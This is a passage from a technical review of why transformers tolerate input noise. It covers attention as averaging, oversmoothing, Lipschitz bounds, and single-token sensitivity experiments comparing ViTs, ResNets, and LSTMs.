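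Linear attention, an approximation that uses less compute, scored 1% on CIFAR-10 after training on foggy images. Guessing would give 10%, so the training run had failed. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues attribute this to unstable gradients. When trained on clean images, linear attention tolerated fog in testing about as well as the other versions, so trouble during training doesn't reliably predict how a finished model handles corrupted inputs.

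### Typing errors are a different kind of noise

A typing error can't be made arbitrarily small the way Gaussian noise in an image can. A language model looks up a learned vector for each token, and a misspelt word may become a different token or split into several. The new vectors may be far from the original one, so a single wrong letter can change the input a lot. Averaging neighbouring pixels helps against image noise, but text has no direct equivalent.

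Bhojanapalli and colleagues cite two earlier findings on text. Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) found that pre-trained transformers were more robust than earlier models on out-of-distribution language benchmarks, though larger ones were not always better. Hsieh and colleagues (2019) found that attention-based models resisted adversarial changes to text better than recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time.

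Neither finding shows how well current language models handle ordinary typing errors. Text from a new source may be correctly spelt, an attacker chooses the most harmful changes rather than random ones, and both studies predate today's large models. The evidence that transformers tolerate noise is therefore much stronger for images than for misspelt text.

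## How attention averages out noise

A vision transformer with the usual patch size cuts an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, and its attention layers compute weighted averages over them. The average of many noisy readings is usually less noisy than a single reading. Attention might therefore remove some of the noise from a picture, whatever the shape of the loss landscape.

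### How much variance an average leaves

Suppose the value vector of token $j$ is $v_j = s_j + \varepsilon_j$, where $s_j$ is the signal and every entry of $\varepsilon_j$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent between tokens. With attention weights $a_j$, the output is

$$\sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j a_j s_j + \sum_j a_j \varepsilon_j .$$

Independent errors have no covariance, so only the squared terms contribute to the variance of the second sum:

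$$\text{noise variance in the output} = \sigma^2 \sum_j a_j^2 .$$

*Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) proves this formula for fixed attention weights. Since the weights are positive and sum to one, the sum of their squares lies between $1/N$ and 1.

| Attention over 196 patches | Noise variance left (%) | Noise standard deviation left (%) |
|---|---|---|
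| Equal weight on all patches | 0.5 | 7 |
| Equal weight on 10 patches, almost none elsewhere | 10 | 32 |
| 0.9 on one patch, the rest shared equally | 81 | 90 |

In the last row, the favoured patch contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the other 195 patches together add only 0.00005. Attention that focuses on one patch therefore passes on nearly all of that patch's noise.

The formula depends on the attention weights but not on how the query and key matrices produce them. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ changes the sharpness of the minimum but leaves every $a_j$ the same, so the same amount of noise gets through. This mechanism can therefore average out noise as well at a sharp minimum as at a flat one.

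A real block removes less noise than the table suggests, because it adds the attention output to the token's own vector. With uniform attention, an identity matrix for $W_V$ and no normalisation, the noise variance in each token rises slightly, to $1.015\sigma^2$. The block still helps if all patches carry the same signal, because the signal doubles and its power quadruples, so the ratio of noise power to signal power falls to about a quarter of its original value. If the patches carry unrelated signals, there is almost no gain.

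### Shared noise and shifting weights

The variance formula assumes independent noise. If the noise in any two tokens has correlation $r$, the output variance becomes

$$\sigma^2\Big(r + (1 - r)\sum_j a_j^2\Big).$$

If the noise in different patches has correlation $r = 0.5$, uniform attention over 196 patches leaves 50.3% of the noise variance, compared with 0.5% for independent noise. At $r = 1$, it leaves all the variance. Sensor grain is close to independent from patch to patch, so averaging reduces it more than fog or a change in brightness, which shifts neighbouring patches together. Attention also creates correlation. After one layer of uniform attention without the residual connection, all tokens carry the same leftover noise, and a second layer can't reduce it.

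The other assumption is that the weights stay fixed. In a transformer they come from the same noisy tokens, so noise also disturbs the scores. If the score of token $j$ changes by a small amount $\xi_j$, its weight changes by

$$\Delta a_j \approx a_j\Big(\xi_j - \sum_l a_l \xi_l\Big).$$

Noise changes the attention weights only if it changes the gaps between scores. To put 0.9 of its attention on one of 196 patches, a token must score that patch about 7.5 higher than each of the others. If noise lowers that patch's score by 1 and raises all the others by 1, the gap shrinks to about 5.5 and the weight falls to about 0.55. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) derives a similar condition for a simplified model of attention, in which attention still concentrates as long as the score advantage exceeds twice the largest score error. Strongly focused attention can therefore stay on its target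 under noise, but it passes on most of the target's own noise.

Shifting weights can also introduce an error that averaging doesn't remove. Let all tokens carry the same signal, and let a single noisy number $x_j = s + \varepsilon_j$ serve as both key and value, so that a query $q$ gives the score $q x_j$. Tokens whose noise happens to be positive then receive more weight if $q$ is positive, and the output is too high on average by about

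$$q\sigma^2\Big(1 - \sum_j a_j^2\Big).$$

For $q = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 196 tokens, this bias is about 0.25, seven times the standard deviation of 0.036 that the fixed-weight formula predicts. Adding more patches doesn't reduce the bias. Max pooling has a similar upward bias.

General results that allow the attention weights to change with the input need further assumptions. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) tracks the correlation between two inputs through an attention layer, but its lemma requires bounded inputs and restricts the value matrix.

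### Repeated averaging and the loss of detail

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, studied what happens when a network applies attention many times. They split the token matrix $X$ into the average over all $n$ tokens and the differences from that average,

$$\mathcal{HC}[X] = X - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top X ,$$

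and call the differences the high-frequency component. They prove that every attention matrix produced by a softmax is a *low-pass filter*, which in their definition means that repeated application makes the differences vanish relative to the average.

Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 0, and each puts 0.9 of its attention on itself and 0.1 on the other. One application of attention changes the values to 0.9 and 0.1, so their difference shrinks by a fifth while their average stays at 0.5. After twelve applications, the difference is 0.07. If each token instead puts 0.99 of its attention on itself, the difference after twelve applications is still 0.78.

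The theorem holds for any scores, but it is less specific to noise than the name suggests. Its "high-frequency" component includes every difference between tokens, so a smooth change in brightness across the picture counts in the same way as a speckle. The theorem also concerns the limit of many layers, and a single layer can increase the differences. Suppose one patch has an error of 1, and half of the 196 patches give it nearly all their attention. The error then spreads to 98 patches, and the norm of the differences grows from about 1 to 7. The doubly stochastic attention that Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues tested prevents this by limiting the total weight that any patch receives.

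Wang and colleagues also bound the effect of one layer. If no score exceeds $\alpha$ in absolute value, then

$$\|\mathcal{HC}[\text{output}]\|_F \le \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha} + n - 1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\,\|\mathcal{HC}[X]\|_F .$$

For 196 patches and $\alpha = 1$, the square root in the bound is about 2.7, so the bound guarantees shrinkage only if the norm of the value matrix is below 0.37. The bound is loose even at $\alpha = 0$, where the square root is still 1 although attention is uniform and erases all differences.

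The differences between tokens contain both image detail and noise, and losing them makes deep networks perform worse. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a plain ViT with 32 layers did worse than one with 24. One of their remedies, FeatScale, learns separate scaling factors for the average and the differences in each attention output. On DeiT-S, a small ViT, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.8% to 80.9% with 12 layers and from 80.5% to 81.3% with 24. The gain was smaller in the deeper network, even though the loss of detail should be worse there. These scores are for clean images, so they don't show whether restoring the differences also restores noise.

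Residual connections complicate the theory. Wang and colleagues argue that such connections only slow the dilution of detail, but Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, show that dilution is not inevitable. In their simplified transformer, every layer has the same attention matrix and the same value and projection weights. If these weights simply multiply each token by a number $h$, each layer of the two-token example multiplies the average by $1 + h$ and the difference by $1 + 0.8h$:

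| $h$ | Average multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Difference relative to average after 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.44 times its initial size |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8.9 times its initial size |

When $h$ is negative, a block that contains a low-pass filter subtracts the average from each token, which sharpens the differences between tokens. Dovonon and colleagues also measured trained models and found that tokens grew more alike with depth in four ViTs trained on ImageNet, but less alike in a small ViT trained on CIFAR. In a BERT-like language model, the similarity between tokens went back and forth. Attention layers can therefore suppress differences even when the whole network does not.

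### Park and Kim's frequency experiments

Park and Kim, who also measured smaller Hessian eigenvalues in a ViT than in a ResNet, applied a Fourier transform to the feature maps of trained networks, the grids of values that each layer produces. They then compared the strength of the highest frequency with that of the lowest. Unlike Wang's split, this comparison distinguishes fine patterns from coarse ones. Attention layers almost always weakened the high frequencies, except in the early part of the ViT, where they strengthened them. Convolutions and the two-layer networks in the ViT strengthened the high frequencies. Attention also tended to reduce the variance between positions in a feature map, while the other layers increased it.

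To test robustness, they transformed random noise $\delta$, kept only a narrow band of frequencies with a mask $M_f$, and added the result to the clean image $x_0$:

$$x_{\text{noise}} = x_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta) \odot M_f\big).$$

High-frequency noise reduced the ResNet's accuracy the most, while low-frequency noise reduced the ViT's the most. Park and Kim infer that convolutions rely on fine texture and attention relies on coarse shape.

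However, noise in the image and patterns across tokens have different frequency scales. With patches 16 pixels wide, the token grid can only represent waves at least 32 pixels long. Finer noise enters through the patch embedding and changes each token separately. If it is random, it is nearly independent from patch to patch, so averaging reduces it well. A long wave shifts neighbouring patches together, so averaging over them does not remove it. The variance formula therefore predicts the weakness that Park and Kim found at low frequencies, if the attention weights are spread out.

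Park and Kim ran a more controlled test on CIFAR-100, using ViTs with attention restricted to small windows. Windows of 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 tokens gave similar errors on clean images, but the larger window was significantly more robust on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of the dataset. This is consistent with averaging, since a uniform average over 9 tokens would leave 11% of the noise variance and one over 25 tokens would leave 4%. Park and Kim acknowledge that such averaging doesn't require attention, and they cite earlier work in which a fixed 2 by 2 blur made convolutional networks more robust, particularly against high-frequency noise.

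### Bounds on how far the output can move

The variance formula describes typical noise. To limit the effect of every possible change, mathematicians use the *Lipschitz constant* of a function, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, prove that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if all token vectors lie in a bounded region. Let $G(x, y)$ be the exponential of the score between two vectors, $\epsilon(G)$ its smallest value, $\|G\|_{\text{Lip}}$ its steepest slope and $\text{diam}(E)$ the width of the region. For vectors with $d$ entries that serve as both keys and values, two queries $q_1$ and $q_2$ give outputs that differ by at most

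$$d^{3/2}\cdot\frac{2\,\|G\|_{\text{Lip}}\,\text{diam}(E)}{\epsilon(G)}\cdot\|q_1 - q_2\|_2 .$$

This guarantee can be far too weak to be useful. For dot-product scores without the usual scaling, vectors of 64 entries and a region of radius 1, its constant is about 15,000, while the true constant is at most 1. This is because the derivative of the output with respect to the query is the covariance matrix of the keys under the attention weights, and no variance can exceed 1 within a region of radius 1. Vuckovic and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be large in practice.

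Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih showed that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the size of the vectors is unlimited, again because large keys make the attention weights switch abruptly. Vuckovic and colleagues obtain a bound for unlimited vectors by replacing the dot product with a score that depends on the distance between vectors. This bound grows only as $\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. For a trained network, they rely on the vectors being bounded in practice, and layer normalisation does keep them within a fixed range.

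A finite Lipschitz constant limits how much attention can amplify noise, but it guarantees that attention reduces noise only if it is below 1. The constant also covers only attention, not the rest of the network. If each of twelve layers could double a disturbance, the bound for the whole stack would allow it to grow by a factor of 4,096. Because the constant is defined with the weights held fixed, it doesn't limit the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights.

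Smoothness can be harmful when a small change in the input should change the answer. In an experiment by Kassner and Schütze, language models completed "A beagle is a type of" with "dog", and gave the same answer when "is" became "is not". Vuckovic and colleagues, who cite the experiment, suggest that attention changes the representation too little when a single word reverses the meaning, but they did not test this.

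### Noisy context points

In *neural processes*, averaging puts attention at a disadvantage. These models receive some points of an unknown function as context and predict its values elsewhere. The basic version averages the representations of all context points equally, while the attention version gives more weight to points that are relevant to the position being predicted. In *Robust Neural Processes for Noisy Data*, Shapira and Rosenbaum (2024) added noise to the context. The noise level sets both the share of noisy points and the standard deviation of their noise. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the true values on smooth random curves (higher is better).

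| Training data | Model | No noise | Level 0.3 | Level 0.6 | Level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Attention | 0.85 | 0.04 | −2.73 | −8.83 |
| Clean | Plain averaging | 0.42 | 0.19 | −0.51 | −1.16 |
| Noisy context, clean targets | Attention | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.81 |
| Noisy context, clean targets | Plain averaging | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.33 | −0.83 |
| Noisy context and targets | Attention | 0.85 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −1.15 |
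| Noisy context and targets | Plain averaging | 0.43 | 0.17 | −0.40 | −0.99 |

After training on clean data, attention did better on clean inputs but much worse on noisy ones. Its predictions bent towards the noisy points and stayed confident there, which log-likelihood penalizes heavily. Plain averaging instead smoothed away real features of the curve.

The noise here is independent between points, so its failure to cancel points to concentrated attention. Suppose the correct answer is 1, the nearest context point has a true value of 1, and nine others have true values of 0. The expected squared error depends on how much noise the points carry:

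| Weight on the nearest point | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 3.25 |
| 0.1 (equal weights) | 0.82 | 1.21 |

Focused attention works better than equal weights when there is little noise, and worse when there is a lot. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) analyses this trade-off for softmax attention over noisy examples. Within a certain range of sharpness $w$, with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the noise variance left in the prediction scales as $\sigma^2 w^{d/2}/n$. In two dimensions, doubling the sharpness doubles this variance.

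Training can make attention more robust to noise. When Shapira and Rosenbaum trained on noisy contexts but scored the predictions against clean targets, the attention model in the table beat plain averaging at every noise level. They say this of attention models generally, but in their figures one attention model did worse than averaging at levels 0.6 and 0.99. When the targets were noisy too, attention again lost its advantage under heavy noise. They then stopped training the model to reproduce its context points and penalised large predicted variances. The attention model then scored −0.21 at level 0.6 and −0.66 at level 0.99, better than any standard model trained on the same noisy data. On periodic curves, however, these changes lowered its score when there was little or no noise.

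### Where averaging accounts for robustness

Averaging is a plausible explanation when the noise differs from patch to patch, the useful signal is shared between patches, and attention is broad. Two studies of image frequencies are consistent with this. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), ViTs resisted high-frequency adversarial changes better than convolutional networks did, and adding convolutional blocks to ViTs could weaken this resistance. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) filtered the test images and found that ViTs relied more on low frequencies than convolutional networks did, while Mixers behaved more like the convolutional networks. A Mixer also combines patches, but its weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so it doesn't have to average.

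Convolutional networks can acquire a similar tolerance through training. When Paul and Chen added single-frequency noise to images, a large ViT and the convolutional BiT model withstood most frequencies, but an ordinary ResNet-50 failed at high ones. They suggest one possible reason is that ViT and BiT were pre-trained on larger datasets. Adversarial training also makes convolutional networks sensitive to low-frequency noise, according to earlier work summarized in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023).

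Averaging offers little protection against an attacker, who can push every patch in the same direction. Uniform attention passes on such a shift at full strength, but reduces independent noise of the same size to a fourteenth of its strength. The attacks tested on CIFAR-10 in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) worked against transformers mainly through low and middle frequencies.

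The ImageNet-C results are harder to explain by averaging. If averaging were the main source of ViTs' robustness, their advantage should be largest for pixel noise and smallest for fog or brightness changes, which affect many patches alike. In Paul and Chen's tests at the highest severity, however, both ViTs compared worst with BiT on noise. Most of the advantage these pre-trained ViTs have on ImageNet-C must therefore come from something else.

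## Sensitivity to noise in a single token, compared across architectures

Vasudeva and colleagues measure how often a network changes its prediction when noise affects a single token. They compare transformers with convolutional, fully connected and recurrent networks, and test whether low sensitivity goes together with corruption robustness and with flat minima. They leave open why transformers are robust.

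### How the measure works

Let an input $X$ consist of $T$ tokens with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$. For images the tokens are patches, even if the network under test doesn't use patches. Add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to one vector $e_\tau$, leave the others alone, and call the result $X^{(\tau)}$. If $f$ is the predicted class, the sensitivity is

$$S(f) = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(X) \neq f(X^{(\tau)})\big],$$

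where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. A value of 0.05 means that noise in a randomly chosen token changes the prediction 5% of the time. The measure extends an older one for functions of bits, which counts the single-bit flips that change the answer. By that count, *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers with random weights are more heavily skewed towards low sensitivity than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

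A network that gives every input the same label has a sensitivity of zero, so a low value means little unless the networks being compared are about equally accurate.

The noise is also stronger than the paper's phrase "small perturbations" suggests. Its variance on CIFAR-10 is 1, while pixel values either run from 0 to 1 or have a standard deviation near 1 after the usual normalisation. In both cases the noise largely obscures the patch, so the measure shows how well a network handles an input with one nearly useless patch.

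### Transformers against convolutional networks

The main comparison uses five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD to similar training accuracy. Each image consists of 64 tokens, which are patches of 4 by 4 pixels. The last column converts the sensitivity into the average number of patches in which noise would change the prediction.

| Network | Learning rate | Sensitivity | Patches that change the prediction |
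|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-simple | 0.2 | 0.0014 | 0.1 |
| ViT-small | 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.3 |
| ConvMixer | 0.06 | 0.0829 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.001 | 0.0827 | 5.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.005 | 0.3673 | 23.5 |

ResNet-18 is about 17 times as sensitive as ViT-small. The two ordinary convolutional networks also differ in sensitivity by a factor of more than four. Changing ViT-small's depth or number of attention heads made little difference, and training it with Adam raised its sensitivity only slightly.

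The comparison includes ConvMixer as a control. Unlike a ResNet, a ViT cuts the image into patches and uses attention, and either could make it less sensitive. ConvMixer also cuts the image into patches, but it processes them with convolutions instead of attention. It is as sensitive as ResNet-18, so patches can't be what makes the ViTs less sensitive. This doesn't prove that attention is responsible, because ConvMixer also differs from a ViT in other ways, such as its normalisation.

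The learning rates are a possible confounder. Except for ResNet-18, the models in the table with lower learning rates had higher sensitivity. But ConvMixer's rate was not far below ViT-small's, and its sensitivity was 17 times as high. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, provides a better check because a ViT and a fully connected network both trained on it at a rate of 0.1. The ViT's sensitivity was 0.0098 and the fully connected network's was 0.0559. So the learning rate may account for some of the differences on CIFAR-10, but the ViTs' low sensitivity doesn't depend on it.

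The gap is much narrower between two pre-trained models that Vasudeva and colleagues tested on ImageNet with noise of variance 15. ViT-L/16 had a sensitivity of 0.0191 and ConvNeXt 0.0342, less than twice as much, and both had an accuracy of 85%. However, the ViT has 307 million weights, while the ConvNeXt was the much smaller "Tiny" version. With a single pair of models, we can't tell whether the difference in sensitivity comes from architecture, size or pre-training.

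### One noisy patch or a noisy picture

Sensor noise covers a whole photograph, not one patch of it. When Vasudeva and colleagues spread weaker noise over the entire CIFAR-10 image, the ViT's advantage shrank from a factor of 17 to a factor of 2:

| Network | Noise in one patch (variance 1) | Noise in the whole image (variance 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0827 | 0.0172 |
| ViT-small | 0.0050 | 0.0082 |

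They conclude that noise in single tokens is the right thing to measure because it separates the architectures more clearly. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a measure to characterise transformers, but a poor one for choosing a measure to explain their robustness to ordinary noise, for which the right-hand column is more relevant.

The amounts of noise in the two columns are closer than their variances make them look. Noise of variance 1 in one patch out of 64 averages 0.016 per pixel over the image, somewhat less than the 0.025 in the other column. Even with slightly less noise overall, concentrating it in one patch made the ResNet almost five times as likely to change its prediction, but made the ViT less likely to do so.

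Averaging with fixed weights can't produce this difference, so whatever protects the ViT from concentrated noise must be non-linear. Under uniform attention over $N$ tokens, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in one token adds variance $\sigma^2/N^2$ to the output. If we spread the same total variance over all the tokens, so that each has variance $\sigma^2/N$, the output variance is again $\sigma^2/N^2$.

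Layer normalisation is one possible explanation for the ViTs' lower sensitivity. It rescales each token separately, so a vector with $D$ entries has a length of about $\sqrt{D}$ before the learned scaling, however strong the noise in that token was. In the usual ViT design, a noisy patch reaches the other tokens only after this step, which limits its influence. ResNet-18 and ConvMixer use batch normalisation, which divides by fixed constants at test time, so stronger noise produces larger values in the next layer. This explanation would fit the CIFAR-10 results, where the gap between the ViTs and the other networks widened as the noise variance rose from 0.5 to 10. It would also fit the narrow gap on ImageNet, because ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation. These experiments did not test the explanation, though, and doing so would require a ViT with batch normalisation or a ResNet with layer normalisation.

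Attention could also help by giving damaged patches so little weight that they are effectively ignored. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) gives this explanation for its finding that ViTs resist natural corruption of individual patches better than convolutional networks do. When an attacker designs the patch, however, ViTs are more vulnerable than convolutional networks. A model with low sensitivity to random noise in a token can therefore still be highly sensitive to the most harmful change to that token.

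### Transformers against recurrent networks on text

For text, Vasudeva and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether two sentences or two questions mean the same. They compared an LSTM with RoBERTa, a transformer in which every token can attend to every other. Both models had four layers and started from random weights. The researchers added the noise to the token vectors after layer normalisation. The noise had a variance of 15, compared with about 1 for the normalised entries, so here too it was much larger than the token's own values.

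| Network | Sentence pairs (MRPC) | Question pairs (QQP) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa with softmax attention | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa with ReLU attention | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The transformer was less sensitive to noise in a single token on both tasks, by a factor of 75 on one and 3 on the other. ReLU attention, which replaces the softmax with a rectifier, was slightly less sensitive still. This may be because softmax tends to concentrate attention on a few tokens, and noise in one of those does more damage.

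The LSTM was most sensitive to the last tokens it read. RoBERTa's sensitivity was fairly even across positions, except at the special token at the start of the sequence, which gathers information about the whole input.

In most of today's large language models, as in GPT-2 but not RoBERTa, each token attends only to those before it. On the question pairs, GPT-2 was more sensitive than RoBERTa but much less sensitive than the LSTM, and like the LSTM it was more sensitive to noise in recent tokens. Some of RoBERTa's advantage may therefore come from attending in both directions. Gaussian noise in a token vector is unlike a typing error, so these results don't establish how well language models handle misspelt text.

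### Whether training prefers insensitive solutions

These comparisons show what the networks learned, but a ViT and a DenseNet differ in many ways. To test for a preference more directly, Vasudeva and colleagues built artificial 50-token sequences labeled $+1$ or $-1$. A network could predict the label equally well from a rare signal token that always matches it or from a majority vote among more common tokens, most of which match it. They trained a single attention layer on two versions of the task. For the last row of the table, they changed the signal token in the test data to indicate the wrong label.

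| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the signal token | 3 | 1 |
| Votes for and against the label | 3 to 2 | 12 to 5 |
| Sensitivity of the signal rule | 0 | 0.0339 |
| Sensitivity of the voting rule | 0.2878 | 0 |
| Accuracy with a misleading signal | 0 | high |

In this experiment, sensitivity is the chance that replacing one token with a random one changes the answer. The first version has three copies of the signal and a vote of 3 to 2, so losing one copy does no harm, but replacing one token can easily overturn the vote. The second has one copy and a vote of 12 to 5, so losing the only copy removes the signal, but replacing one token cannot overturn the vote. The accuracies in the last row show that the layer relied on the signal in the first version and on the vote in the second, so it learned the less sensitive rule both times. A preference for using few tokens would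 not explain both results, because it would have favoured the signal in both versions.

The preference is real, but it need not come from attention, because a linear classifier that counts tokens and separates the two labels by the widest possible margin would show the same one. With $n_s$ copies of the signal, a lead of $n_d$ votes, and $m$ kinds of voting token per label, the best weights are proportional to $n_s/2$ for the signal and $n_d/(2m)$ for each vote. In the first version ($m = 16$) they are 1.5 and 0.03, so a misleading signal gives a score of $-4.5 + 0.03$, which has the wrong sign. In the second ($m = 20$) they are 0.5 and 0.175, so the score is $-0.5 + 7 \times 0.175 = 0.725$, and the prediction is right.

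The theory has a similar weakness. For functions of bits, Vasudeva and colleagues prove a form of *spectral bias*, a tendency to learn simple components of a function first. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of input bits. In very wide networks, an eigenvalue $\mu_k$ determines how quickly training picks up products of $k$ bits, and the proof gives

$$\mu_0 \ge \mu_2 \ge \mu_4 \ge \dots, \qquad \mu_1 \ge \mu_3 \ge \mu_5 \ge \dots$$

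Functions built from products of few bits are less sensitive, so this ordering favours low sensitivity. It does so only weakly, because it doesn't compare products of an even number of bits with products of an odd number. The proof also assumes *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax. Fully connected networks obey the same ordering, so the theorem can't explain why transformers end up less sensitive than fully connected networks. The paper lists this among its limitations.

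*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a stronger statement about transformers with random weights. On sufficiently long inputs, there is zero probability of drawing a transformer for which every possible input has at least one bit whose flip changes the output. But the same theory predicts that transformers can't learn to report the first bit of a string, which they do learn at practical lengths, so the theorem may be of little use for inputs of only 64 patches.

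### From low sensitivity to robustness

For functions of bits, low sensitivity guarantees some robustness. Let $x$ be a random string and let $x'$ be a noisy copy that keeps each bit with probability $\rho$ and otherwise redraws it at random. If flipping one bit can change the answer for at most $S_{\max}$ of the bits of any string, then Vasudeva and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr\big[f(x) \neq f(x')\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \rho^{\,S_{\max}^2}\Big).$$

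With $\rho = 0.98$, the noise flips 1% of the bits. The output of a function with $S_{\max} = 3$ then changes at most 8.3% of the time.

The bound depends on the most sensitive input, whereas the experiments measure an average. The difference can be enormous. A function of 20 bits that gives one answer for a single string and the opposite answer for all the others has $S_{\max} = 20$, and the bound allows it to change its answer almost 50% of the time, although it hardly ever does. The proof can be adapted to the average. If $W_k$ is the share of the function made up of products of $k$ bits, the probability of a change is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \sum_k \rho^k W_k)$, and the average number of sensitive bits is $\bar{S} = \sum_k k W_k$. Since $\rho^k \ge 1 - k(1 - \rho)$,

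$$\Pr\big[f(x) \neq f(x')\big] \le \frac{1 - \rho}{2}\,\bar{S}.$$

This version supports using an average, but it still concerns independent bit flips, not fog or blur in a photograph.

The evidence for images comes from CIFAR-10-C, where Vasudeva and colleagues tested their networks on 14 types of corruption at the second mildest of five severities. Both ViTs beat ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost all of them, including several weather and digital corruptions that look nothing like the noise in the sensitivity measure. However, these networks are weak for CIFAR-10. The accuracy axis on their chart, which includes clean images, is labelled only up to 73%, while the convolutional network that Foret and colleagues trained with SAM classified 98.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Better-trained convolutional networks might compare differently.

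A correlation across four networks can't show that low sensitivity causes robustness, so Vasudeva and colleagues also lowered the sensitivity of ViT-small without changing its architecture. They did this in two ways:

- *Augmentation* added training images with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 over the whole picture and kept their labels. It cut the sensitivity from 0.0050 to 0.0007.
- *Regularisation* added a term to the loss, the squared difference between the outputs for a clean image and for the same image with noise in one random patch. It cut the sensitivity to 0.0026.

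Both methods improved accuracy on corrupted images, mostly for noise and blur. The gain on noise is expected because the networks trained on noise, so it isn't evidence of robustness to an unseen corruption. The gain on blur is better evidence, since neither method used blurred images. Noise training therefore makes a ViT more robust and also less sensitive, but this doesn't show that sensitivity explains the robustness gap between ViTs and convolutional networks. Showing that would require giving a ResNet the same low sensitivity and checking whether the gap closes.

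Low sensitivity is a disadvantage when the right answer depends on fine distinctions. *Trapped by simplicity* trained transformers on noisy bits to recover the noise-free rule. They succeeded for some simple rules on which LSTMs failed, but typically not for random rules that depend on only a few of the bits. The function that predicts best from noisy bits can be less sensitive than the true rule, in which case the transformers' bias towards simple functions leads them to the wrong one.

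### The link to flat minima

Vasudeva and colleagues also report that lower sensitivity goes with flatter minima. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight and measured how far the outputs moved and how often the predictions changed. The comparison involves one architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without the regulariser:

| ViT-small | Input sensitivity | Average change in output | Share of predictions changed |
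|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0050 | 39.2 | 0.53 |
| With the regulariser | 0.0026 | 9.0 | 0.40 |

The fourfold drop in the third column probably overstates the flattening. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant below one shrinks both the output changes and the regularisation term without changing any prediction, so training can reduce that term simply by shrinking the outputs. The share of changed predictions doesn't depend on this scale, and it fell by only a quarter. The weight noise still changed 40% of the predictions in the regularised network, so it is too large to reveal much about the curvature close to the minimum.

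The learning rate was also higher with the regulariser (0.16) than in ordinary training (0.1). For plain gradient descent, this lowers the largest stable curvature from 20 to 12.5, so some flattening might have occurred even without the regulariser.

There is nevertheless a good reason to expect a link. Write the network as $g(Wx)$, where $W$ is the first layer and $g$ is everything after it, and let $g'$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $Wx$. Then

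$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = W^\top g', \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial W} = g'\,x^\top .$$

Both derivatives contain $g'$, so if training against input noise makes the later layers less responsive, the output also becomes less sensitive to the first layer's weights. But training can also reduce the derivative with respect to the input by shrinking $W$, and then the derivative with respect to the weights needn't change. The two will often change together within one architecture and training recipe, but they needn't do so across architectures.

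That does not contradict the finding by Chen and colleagues that a ViT can end at a sharper minimum than a ResNet. Vasudeva and colleagues do not report sharpness for ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 or ConvMixer. The regulariser could make a ViT both flatter and less sensitive even if an ordinary ViT is sharper and less sensitive than a ResNet. Results on the number of attention heads also hint that sharpness and sensitivity can vary separately. Park and Kim found that doubling the heads cut a ViT's average positive curvature by about a third, whereas going from 16 to 32 heads left the sensitivity of ViT-small almost unchanged. These were different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

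Another limitation is that the image experiments measure sensitivity on the training set, because they were designed to find out what kind of function training tends to produce. Robustness matters on new images, where the network may be less certain. For the two text tasks, repeating the measurement on validation data gave the same ranking. Two networks that fit their training data equally well may also differ in sensitivity because one has trained for longer. In a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, sensitivity fell steadily between epochs 3,000 and 9,800, although training accuracy had levelled off long before and test accuracy was still low.

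The evidence linking sensitivity to sharpness is stronger for tasks that require high sensitivity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function of a long bit string must be at a very sharp minimum.

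## PARITY: when sensitivity to the input forces a sharp minimum

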